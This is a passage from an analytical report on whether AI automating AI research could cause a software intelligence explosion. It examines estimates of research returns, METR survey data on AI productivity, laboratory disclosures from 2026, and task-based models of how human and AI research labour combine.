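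That last figure is a tenth of the others and comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help only at large scale contributed 2,700-fold, leaving a factor of 2.6 from the rest. If that remainder were the right measure for a world with fixed hardware, r would be about 0.1.

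| Source | Field | Research input | Progress | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests per day | Computing time at equal strength | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Vision | Authors | Training compute at equal accuracy | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought | All algorithms | Programmers and graduates | Median gain in efficiency | 4 | None |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | Training compute at equal performance | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
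| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | Papers | Training compute at equal accuracy | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | Training compute at equal performance | 0.96 | None |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Laboratory staff | Compute at equal performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The intervals for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate cover 95% of the probability, and the others cover 90%.

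### From 1.4 to 1.2

In Forethought's simulations, the median r_cog of 1.2 starts from Epoch's 1.4 for vision. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments.

| Running estimate | Adjustment | Basis for its size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | Epoch's estimate for vision |
| 2.8 | Twice as high, because efficient training also makes better models possible | Small experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity 2.5 |
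| 4 | 45% higher, for improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and prompting | Judgement |
| 3 | A quarter lower, because compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement |
| 1.7 | Multiplication by 9/16, because there are no new scales of hardware with easy gains to find | Two estimates of progress in vision, with doubling times of 9 and 16 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 lower, because software will be closer to its ceiling when ASARA arrives | An assumed ceiling ten factors of ten away, with three used up by 2030 |

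The two upward steps nearly triple the estimate and the three downward steps cut it by about 70%, so the result ends up close to the starting value, partly by chance. If the starting value were Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 for vision, the same steps would give about 1.1.

Even the steps based on numbers involve a good deal of judgement. The factor of 9/16 compares Epoch's doubling time for vision, 9 months, with OpenAI's 16 months, measured at a fixed level of capability. But the 95% interval for Epoch's estimate is 4 to 25 months, so the difference may be noise.

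The two cuts for fixed hardware are more defensible than their origins suggest. Together they reduce r to 42% of its previous value. Davidson and Houlden's own equations give labour and compute equal weight. If the two had grown at the same rate in the past, labour would account for half of the measured progress, and the right cut would be to 50%. At OpenAI's growth rates, it would be to 40%. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, however, labour would account for only about a quarter of the progress, and the chain of adjustments to r would end at about 0.7.

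The doubling for better models matters most. Without it, the chain ends at 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also give an estimate of 1 to 2 that counts only gains in running costs, and they conclude that r_cog is still fairly likely to be above 1. But they leave out the three downward adjustments, which apply equally when software is measured by running costs. Including them would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. So the case for acceleration depends on assuming that a more capable model is worth considerably more than extra copies of the old one.

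Finally, Davidson and Houlden set their range from one third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6. This range gives a 58% chance that r_cog is above 1. If the median had been 0.8 instead of 1.2, a range set the same way would have given about 40%.

### Which people to count

Tadepalli's estimate divides efficiency growth by research input growth, so it is easy to test. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of 2.5. The estimate of r is therefore above 1 if research input grew more slowly than that and below 1 if it grew faster. In the baseline, research input grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which puts r just above 1.

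| Yearly growth in research input | What it measures | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23-fold | Research and engineering staff across the sector | 4.4 |
| 1.9-fold | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 1.4 |
| 2.1-fold | Software researchers, inferred from a growth model | 1.2 |
| 2.4-fold | Staff of leading laboratories | 1.07 |
| 3.2-fold | Staff and experiment compute combined | 0.8 |

The upper end of Tadepalli's range for yearly growth in researchers, 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold, is Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of staff and compute. The lower end has no source of its own and is set the same distance below the baseline, so the range does not reflect uncertainty about hiring. If the number of researchers had grown 3.2-fold a year, r would be 0.8. But if 3.2 is the growth of staff and compute together, then 0.8 is the return on both, and the return on labour alone is lower.

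Tadepalli reports that knowing the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11% for knowing the exact growth rate of research input. The 11% is low partly because the range used for input growth leaves out the sector-wide figure of 23% a year, which would quadruple the estimated return to research, r.

Which figure is right depends on where the ideas come from. If the leading laboratories make nearly all the progress themselves, their own staff are the right input. If they also rely on universities and smaller companies, part of the input has grown more slowly, so r is higher. Erdil and colleagues point out that the gap between narrow and broad counts is widest in young fields, where a narrow count can grow quickly from a small base. They often cannot tell from the data which count explains progress best, because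 no measure of input does better than assuming research has no effect.

Another problem is that laboratory staff include people who do no research. OpenAI has had to hire salespeople, lawyers and support staff as well as researchers since it released ChatGPT. Suppose that a company grows from 1,000 to 2,400 employees in a year (2.4-fold), while its research staff grows from 500 to 950 (1.9-fold). Using total staff gives an r of 1.07, but the correct value is 1.4. If research staff grew proportionally faster than other staff, using total staff would give too high an r. Neither OpenAI's total nor the estimate for all laboratories separates researchers from other staff.

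The quality of the staff may also have changed, which Eth and Davidson mention as a weakness of the vision estimate. If laboratories hired their best people first, later recruits add less research per person than earlier ones, and r is again higher than it appears. Research done by AI has the opposite effect, making r lower than it appears. Tadepalli assumes that AI did only a small part of the research during the period, so that headcount can measure the whole research input.

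The periods also differ, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and the other efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012. If laboratories hired more slowly before 2022, dividing the older efficiency gains by the recent growth rate of staff makes the estimate of r too low.

Using the same three years for everything would not entirely solve this, because software growth moves only gradually to its new steady rate when hiring speeds up. With λ at 0.6 and research input growing by 0.86 log points a year, the law of motion implies that about 40% of the remaining gap closes each year, so a fifth of it remains after three years. A sudden hiring boom therefore makes r look lower than it is for a while, and a slowdown makes it look higher.

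### From human to AI researchers

Eth and Davidson apply the r estimated from human research to AI research, although nobody has data on how software responds to AI effort. Ho and Whitfill doubt that the law of motion supports this extrapolation. Economists designed the equation for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. After ASARA, research labour would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, it rises 900-fold overnight, which is nearly ten doublings. At OpenAI's recent rate of hiring, ten doublings of staff would take about eight years, during which people could divide up the work, learn from earlier results and wait for experiments to finish.

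The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. With the λ of 0.6, each added researcher contributes less than the one before, but the contribution never falls to zero. The missing limit affects the size of the first jump more directly than it affects r, which describes what happens over many doublings. But if λ is much lower for sudden increases in researchers than for gradual hiring, the r estimated from hiring data will overstate how strongly progress feeds on itself in its early, fastest phase.

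It is also unclear what counts as doubling AI labour. Doubling the number of employees adds people with different training and ideas, but doubling AI labour might mean running two copies of the same system or having one smarter system. Ho and Whitfill note that most models treat improvement as an increase in numbers, although people who talk about an intelligence explosion usually mean that AI gets smarter. They suggest that greater intelligence may be worth far more in research than greater numbers, which would raise r. But if output were also measured in intelligence, they add, its past growth would probably look much slower, which would lower r.

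### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical work on the existing data will not settle whether r is above 1. The data cover few doublings, the inputs are proxies, and progress is often measured only as an average rate, which hides any recent acceleration, such as the one that reasoning models may have brought. They propose experiments instead.

An experiment could measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms by changing the data and keeping everything else the same. Existing studies compare published models that differ in many ways at once. If most of the progress comes from data, a software intelligence explosion would seem less likely.

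Another experiment would randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and compare how much they discover. This would help to show how much progress people can make when compute is scarce. It would be most informative about α, the weight on labour, which is one half in Davidson and Houlden's model and one third in Ho and Whitfill's. That difference alone determines whether several of the earlier estimates are above or below 1.

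Researchers could also test how often an algorithm that works in small training runs works in large ones. If it usually does, a laboratory can search for improvements with small runs, and a fixed stock of compute will hold it back less. But checking this at the scale of the largest models requires a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments alone to resolve the question, partly because the equations used to interpret the results may still be wrong.

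None of these experiments varies the number of researchers. To study the effect of that number, Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether most software advances come from the same few people. If they do, a laboratory can double its staff without nearly doubling its research input, and every estimate that divides by total staff underestimates r.

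## Do the estimates hold once AI labour is counted as well?

Dividing software growth by headcount growth gives the right r only if people supplied nearly all of the research labour. Tadepalli states this assumption openly, and it is reasonable for most of the years behind his estimate of 1.07 but doubtful for 2025 and 2026. If AI did part of the work, research input grew faster than headcount, so the true r is lower than the calculation gives.

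### Adding AI labour to the staff count

Suppose AI tools multiply each researcher's contribution by u. Total labour is then H · u, and its growth is a sum:

growth of labour = growth of H + growth of u

Only the growth of u affects the estimate of r. If AI had doubled everyone's contribution long ago and added nothing since, labour and headcount would grow at the same rate and the old estimate would not change.

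A rough value for u comes from a survey that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026. It asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced because of AI, and put the question in three ways. One version asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, an employer would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. If u rose from 1 to 1.4 over two years, it grew by 0.17 log points a year. If it rose to 2, it grew by 0.35. Adding these to the staff growth in Tadepalli's calculation gives:

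r = 0.92 / (0.86 + 0.17) = 0.89

r = 0.92 / (0.86 + 0.35) = 0.76

The margin was already thin, since a gain of about 13% over two years would bring r down to 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, which draw each input at random from a plausible range, r exceeds 1 in 56% of draws. By a rough calculation, the correction would lower that share to about 40% with the smaller gain and about 25% with the larger one.

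The two-year span is a guess. METR's respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Those answers imply that u grew by 0.43 log points in the year to March 2026, half as fast as the laboratories' staff, and would grow by about 0.22 in the following year. If software had kept improving at 0.92 log points a year, r for the year to March 2026 would be only about 0.7.

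That is probably too low, because half the weight in the 0.92 is on older studies, from years when AI did almost none of the research. The other half is on the 1.17 log points a year inferred from recent prices of openly available models. Using that figure alone, r is 1.36 on headcount and between 0.97 and 1.14 after the correction. Software growth also responds to extra effort with a delay, so a burst of AI labour raises the denominator of r well before it has its full effect on the numerator.

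The correction is also smaller if compute counts as a research input. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 gives staff only a third of the weight, so adding the AI gain to staff growth lowers the estimate to between 0.87 and 0.91.

### How far to trust the survey

METR recruited its respondents through GitHub, conference and university directories, social media and its staff's networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The sample includes 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, but also 129 academics and doctoral students. METR would like to repeat the survey inside the major AI companies, where researchers may gain more because they get the strongest models first and use them heavily.

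The survey answers are probably too high. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they know about the earlier experiment.

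Exaggeration distorts a growth rate less than a level. If people overstate their gains by the same proportion each year, the error cancels out of the change from 1.3 to 2, but not out of the two-year calculation, which starts from a true value of 1.

A correction based on speed would be much larger. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, which would put r at about 0.65. But people who can build something in an afternoon build things they would never have spent a week on, such as an interactive dashboard that hardly matters to the project. METR therefore treats value as the better guide to what an employee contributes.

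Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. Tadepalli excludes METR's late 2025 follow-up, which involved 57 developers, from his data because, according to METR, participants chose which tasks to submit and reported their time unreliably. In an update, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance.

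### Faster software progress

A correction in the other direction could be much larger. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly software progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and Tadepalli's pooled figure of 2.5-fold is towards the bottom of that range. Dividing each estimate by the same growth in labour gives very different values of r.

| Yearly gain | What improved | r on headcount alone | r if AI's gain was 1.4 times over two years | r if it was 2 times |
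|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 3-fold | Initial training, language models generally | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.46 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 2.68 | 2.24 | 1.91 |

Counting AI labour lowers r by 17% to 29%, while moving from the lowest software estimate to the highest raises it almost sixfold. Even with a generous count of AI labour, the tenfold figure that Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026 still implies that software research has a return well above 1.

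That figure warrants caution because any measure of recent efficiency depends on estimates of the compute that went into models since 2024, and those estimates are uncertain. The estimates for all stages of development may also include gains from AI taking on new kinds of task. Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as efficiency, but he treats a wider range of tasks separately because, in his model, doing more kinds of task cannot make up for slow progress in efficiency.

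Estimates based on prices vary even more widely. The raw price of a fixed level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those falls partly reflect better hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. One estimate is that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts running costs tenfold, but a company whose hardware had stopped growing could not keep increasing training compute this way.

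### Counting inputs by what they cost

Cunningham and colleagues avoid asking people how productive they feel. They add up the growth of each research input, with each weighted by its share of the laboratory's research spending:

growth of research input = (staff share × staff growth) + (experiment share × growth of experiment compute) + (inference share × growth of inference compute)

These weights are right only if the laboratory divides its budget sensibly, but even a misjudged budget shows what the laboratory believes each input is worth. The AI researchers are the third term in this accounting, since the laboratory pays for them by paying for the chips they run on.

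For staff, there is a usable growth rate of two- to threefold a year and a share of about a third, taken from the cost of training models. For experiments, one estimate is that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, and studies of Chinese companies and an open model family found similar proportions. But these are shares of compute, and the formula needs a share of all research spending. For the growth of experiment compute, Cunningham and colleagues use the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year. They have neither a growth rate nor a share for inference, which their table marks "No data available."

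OpenAI's statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding assistance rose 100-fold in six months is not enough to estimate how much AI researchers added to research input, because that depends on the starting share. Leaving aside growth in the whole budget, the amount they added over a period is roughly equal to the increase in their share of spending. If a 100-fold increase took the share from 0.1% to 10%, they added about 0.1 log points in half a year, or 0.2 at a yearly rate, which is a large correction. If it took the share from 0.01% to 1%, they added 0.02 at a yearly rate, which is too small to matter.

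Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the OpenAI figure implies that research input is growing much faster now than in the past. They still leave inference out of their baseline, partly because its share is probably low and partly because their figure for software progress dates from 2024, before coding agents were common.

They also suggest avoiding the shares by subtracting growth in input prices from growth in total research spending. But nobody has published figures for total spending over time, and no existing price index suits a budget in which chips get cheaper every year and salaries do not.

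### The 15% threshold

The same accounting leads to a test of whether AI progress would accelerate with no growth in staff or hardware. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

- the return to research, r
- the gain in research input for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points that better software adds, for each log point of software progress

Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1 because software efficiency, staff and experiment compute have all grown about threefold a year. They take the last number, 6.5, from a regression of models' index scores on the compute used to train them, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds as much, which is uncertain because some software improvements help only in very large training runs.

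With a return of 1, each doubling of software needs a doubling of research input. One doubling of software comes with a gain of 4.5 index points, so that gain must double research input for the next doubling. This requires about 0.15 log points per index point, which Cunningham and colleagues state as a 15% gain in research productivity. Their example is Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models one point apart. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

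The comparison figure of 9% rests on weaker evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025, scores 16 points below Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period between the two models' releases and a fourfold benefit at the end, which works out to about 9% a point. The fourfold figure comes from a poll of Anthropic's own staff, which METR describes as a 130-person Slack poll. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

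With METR's gain of 1.4 to 2 times, the estimate falls from 9% a point to between 2% and 4%. Even a true fourfold gain for staff would raise research input by much less if staff are only one of several inputs. With a weight of one third on labour, the estimate is about 3% a point. The 9% is closer to a ceiling on the average gain over those months than to a central estimate.

But it is an average, so it may hide a rise. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The METR answers are consistent with that, since respondents attributed more of the gain to the year to March 2026 than to all the time before it.

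The threshold, like r, depends on the disputed figure for software progress. If software improves tenfold a year and inputs grow threefold, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. If the return is 0.89 or 0.76, as in the corrected estimates, the threshold rises to 17% or 20%. The conclusion that progress is not yet accelerating on its own therefore depends on that figure too.

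The cost shares allow another check on the 9% figure, one that Cunningham and colleagues do not carry out. In their model, the gain per index point is the share of research spending that goes to inference, multiplied by the value of one point in extra inference compute. They derive 0.15 to 0.3 for the value of one point from earlier studies. To reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. Even a gain of 9% per point would require a share of 30% to 60%, far above any they assume.

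Either the fourfold gain is badly overstated, or one of the other numbers is wrong. The range of 0.15 to 0.3 may be wrong, since the estimates behind it combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. Laboratories may also get much more value from AI researchers than they spend on them, as buyers often do with a new tool, in which case spending shares understate AI's contribution. A laboratory that had noticed this would move more of its compute to AI researchers, and the 100-fold increase at OpenAI seems to be an example.

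### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Most of the evidence on research inside the leading companies is about code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, which separates engineering from research and counts writing code as engineering, along with building infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Faster coding also shifts the delay to other steps. At Anthropic, human review of the code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The eightfold increase therefore cannot be used as an estimate of u.

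In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This can be consistent with a fourfold gain among its staff. In Forethought's equations, multiplying labour by four speeds up progress by only 4^0.3, or about 1.5 times, because extra labour leads to duplicated work and experiments still need compute. A pace just short of double would allow for a nearly tenfold increase in labour, so Anthropic's statement puts only a loose limit on AI's share of the work.

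A more direct measure is Anthropic's index of automation, which Favaro and Wright describe in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). According to Tadepalli, they divided the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of the work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check how it rated a given task.

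The index does not translate directly into u. If people spent no time on the tasks that Claude leads and moved that time to the remaining 74% of the work, each remaining task would get about 1.35 times as much staff time. That is close to the low end of METR's range, but the gain would have arrived within six months. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so they must save less time than this. The weights could also distort the trend. Staff spend less time on a category as AI takes it over, so if Anthropic updates the weights, the most automated categories will count for less and less.

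Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rated from 0 to 5 how much current AI systems automate each one. Outsiders can dispute individual ratings, which they cannot do with Anthropic's. But the ratings are Epoch AI's judgements, made from outside the laboratories, and it presents the list as a first attempt.

OpenAI's evidence is about how long AI can work unaided. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose and specify the work. OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, which, according to Fortune (2026), would set its own research questions and need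 less supervision.

Even well-defined tasks take up staff time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, which would affect u very differently. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments, and planning was only a small part of their work.

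OpenAI also found that its active experimenters ran more experiments each in August than ever before, and that the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex. Its compute had also grown substantially. Either change would have let each person run more experiments, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI labour. The spending formula would separate the two effects if OpenAI published the shares of its research budget that go to AI labour and to compute.

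Choosing research directions matters more in the long run than writing code, and there is some evidence on how well AI does it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while 2025 models did so 50% of the time. They also cite mixed results from outside Anthropic, including a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly and another in which AI systems attempting whole projects showed weaknesses in judgement and execution.

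Nearly all the figures from inside laboratories come from companies that choose what to measure and publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the evidence on automated AI research "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" and suggests that transparency rules could improve it. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and inference spending broken down by type of work and over time. These two series would replace the survey answers in the correction to r, and would show whether the 100-fold increase at OpenAI began at 0.01% or 0.1% of the budget.

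## When does the number of human researchers stop mattering?

When the number of human researchers stops mattering depends on how a model combines human and AI labour. If total research labour is the simple sum L = H + N, where H is human labour and N is AI labour, human researchers stop mattering soon after AI labour outgrows human labour. If some research tasks need a person, extra AI labour can make each researcher more valuable for a while. In that case, human researchers stop mattering only when AI has learned to do nearly all of the tasks.

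### When people and AI simply add up

Under the simple sum, 1% more human researchers increases cognitive labour by H/(H+N) per cent. Forethought's exponent on labour is 0.3 when experiment compute is fixed. The table uses this exponent to calculate how doubling the number of human researchers changes the pace of software progress if AI labour stays the same.

| AI labour | Human share of labour | Gain in pace from doubling headcount |
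|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23% |
| Equal to headcount | 50% | 13% |
| 9 times headcount | 10% | 2.9% |
| 99 times headcount | 1% | 0.3% |
| 899 times headcount | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The last row matches Davidson and Houlden's assumption that labour rises 900-fold when ASARA (AI that can fully automate AI research) arrives. A company that doubled its staff that day would gain about three hours of progress over the following year.

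The figure of 900 may even be low. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one company could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate comes from OpenAI's inference compute, which can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and from the roughly 500,000 tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person a working day. It assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and that the company would leave no inference compute for customers. But even a hundredth of the estimate, 200,000 AI researchers, would outnumber a staff of 5,000 by 40 to one. Doubling the staff would then speed up progress by about 0.7%.

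### Can hiring keep up?

Companies keep adding staff, so growth rates matter as well. Suppose compute is fixed, people still do most of the research, and headcount grows at a steady rate. Software then grows at r_cog times that rate, where r_cog is the return on research labour alone. AI labour is proportional to software, so the two grow at the same rate.

If r_cog is above 1, AI labour grows faster than the number of human researchers, even while they still do most of the work. Once AI supplies most of the labour, progress accelerates, and no steady rate of hiring can catch up.

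If r_cog is below 1, AI labour grows more slowly than headcount while people do most of the work. If AI already does most of the work, its growth fades towards zero while headcount keeps growing exponentially, so people would eventually supply most of the labour again. The threshold for an explosion, r_cog = 1, is therefore also the threshold for AI labour to permanently outgrow a growing staff.

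Headcount could take a very long time to overtake AI labour, though. At 2.3-fold growth a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, headcount needs about eight years to rise 900-fold, and AI labour would keep growing in the meantime. With the lowest r_cog in Forethought's range, 0.4, an eightfold initial speed-up and no ceiling on software, AI labour grows ever more slowly, but headcount still needs more than 20 years to overtake it. By then, a company that began with 1,000 researchers would employ over 100 billion. With r_cog closer to 1, catching up takes longer still. Under the simple sum, then, even if the explosion fails, the number of human researchers does not set the pace of progress again within any period that a company could plan for.

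### Leaving people out of the equation

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, leave out headcount altogether. In the supplement to their September 2026 paper, research labour is proportional to software, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. They justify this separately for two kinds of software progress. If progress makes AI cheaper to run, a company can run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. If progress comes from better training, the company gets smarter systems instead of more of them. They assume that these smarter systems are worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

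Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress could accelerate by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months, at which point progress that used to take a year takes about five weeks.

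A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers would more than double the pace, as if they never duplicated each other's work. Erdil and colleagues found that the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from the data much more precisely than either one alone. If the ratio stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, as Forethought assumes, progress still accelerates, with each doubling taking 89% as long as the last, but the tenfold rise takes about three years instead of a year and a half.

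Leaving people out affects these figures less than the choice of λ does, provided that AI can do every research task. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the possible obstacles, and say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would constrain progress.

### The date of parity

AI would contribute as much to research as people do before human researchers could be ignored. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines parity as the point when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would, which in the simple sum is when N = H. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

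They argue that the date matters because AI research effort grows much faster than the number of human researchers. They calculate that this effort grows at least 25-fold a year, from a tenfold gain in running efficiency and a 2.5-fold expansion of inference compute, while the world's supply of researchers grows by at most 4% a year. They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster, which compares 2,400% with 4%. Counted in doublings per year, it still grows about 80 times faster.

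At these rates, people supply 4% of the labour a year after AI labour equals human labour, and under 0.2% after two years. AI's share rises from 1% to 99% in about three years. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, where AI effort grows fivefold a year, this takes about six years.

This calculation covers all of science and includes hardware growth. The tenfold efficiency gain comes mostly from larger training runs, since the calculation uses estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and training algorithms improve threefold. With hardware fixed, only the threefold gain remains, or about ninefold with improvements made after training. The staff of AI companies is also growing far faster than 4% a year. With staff growing 2.3-fold a year, AI's share of research labour would take about 35 years to rise from 1% to 99% at a threefold yearly gain, and about seven years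 at a ninefold gain, unless AI labour sped up software progress along the way. On fixed hardware, parity is therefore a sharp turning point only if the feedback loop is already strong.

### Tasks that only people can do

The simple sum fails if research consists of different tasks and AI can do only some of them. Economists had a model of this before they applied it to AI research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, divides the economy into many tasks, each done by people until it is automated. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another, and the tasks that people still do limit total output.

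The idea goes back to economist William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower-improving sectors grow. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

In their model, automating one more task lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more human work, but it also spreads the same machines over more tasks. Automation therefore raises output only if each automated task already has more machine input than each human task has human input.

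In one of their examples, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. The economy grows at a steady exponential rate, and the share of tasks left to people falls towards zero. People still earn about two thirds of total income, because their few tasks are essential and expensive. A small share of the tasks can account for a large share of the value, so a laboratory could report that AI does 90% of its work and still depend on its staff.

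### The ceiling on research input

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper applies this structure to AI research, with AI labour in place of machines. AI can do a share m of the research tasks, and people can do all of them. Within a task that AI can do, human and AI labour add together. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. The company assigns its people and AI researchers so as to maximise research output. The model leaves out experiment compute, so labour is the only research input.

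While few tasks are automated, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, and research input is:

R = [ m^(1/σ) · N^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−m)^(1/σ) · H^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

As AI labour becomes unlimited, the term containing N vanishes and R reaches a ceiling:

ceiling = H · (1−m)^(−1/(1−σ))

The ceiling is the product of two factors. First, people move to the tasks that aren't automated, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1−m) times as much human work. Second, abundant output on the automated tasks makes up for some of the remaining scarcity, by a factor of (1−m)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If σ were 0, the second factor would be 1, and automating half of the tasks could at most double research input. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling with half of the tasks automated is 5.9 times what the staff could do alone.

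When m rises above N/(H+N), each automated task has less AI labour than each human task has human labour. Research input is then highest if some people move back to the automated tasks until every task gets the same amount of labour. With labour spread evenly, research input equals H + N. So people can stop mattering before AI can do everything, as long as the remaining tasks are few enough for the human staff to cover with time to spare.

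If AI labour is worth 30 times the human research staff and σ is 0.61, human and AI labour add together once m reaches 30/31, or about 97%.

| Automated share (m) | Research input, as a multiple of the staff's own | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour | Gain in research input from 1% more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.98% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.90% |
| 0.75 | 15 | 35 | 0.59% |
| 0.9 | 28 | 367 | 0.19% |
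| 0.97 or more | 31 | over 8,000 | 0.03% |

When half of the tasks are automated, hiring more human researchers is still nearly as useful, relative to the size of the whole effort, as it was before AI. By the time 90% of tasks are automated, most of that benefit is gone because AI labour is now scarcer than human labour.

As AI labour grows, it stops being scarce, and the number of human researchers matters again. With m still at 0.9 and AI labour at 900 times the staff, 1% more people raises research input by 0.68%. With the exponent of 0.3 used earlier, doubling headcount speeds up progress by about 14%, compared with 0.03% under the simple sum. For the simple sum to be accurate at this level of AI labour, AI would have to be able to do 99.9% of the tasks. Davidson and Houlden's model, which ignores people from the first day, is therefore accurate only if automation is almost complete.

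The results depend heavily on σ. With 30-fold AI labour and 90% of tasks automated, 1% more people adds 0.19% at a σ of 0.61, 0.65% at 0.3 and the full 1% at 0. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, and the simulations allow values from 0 to 0.83.

### Two conditions for an explosion

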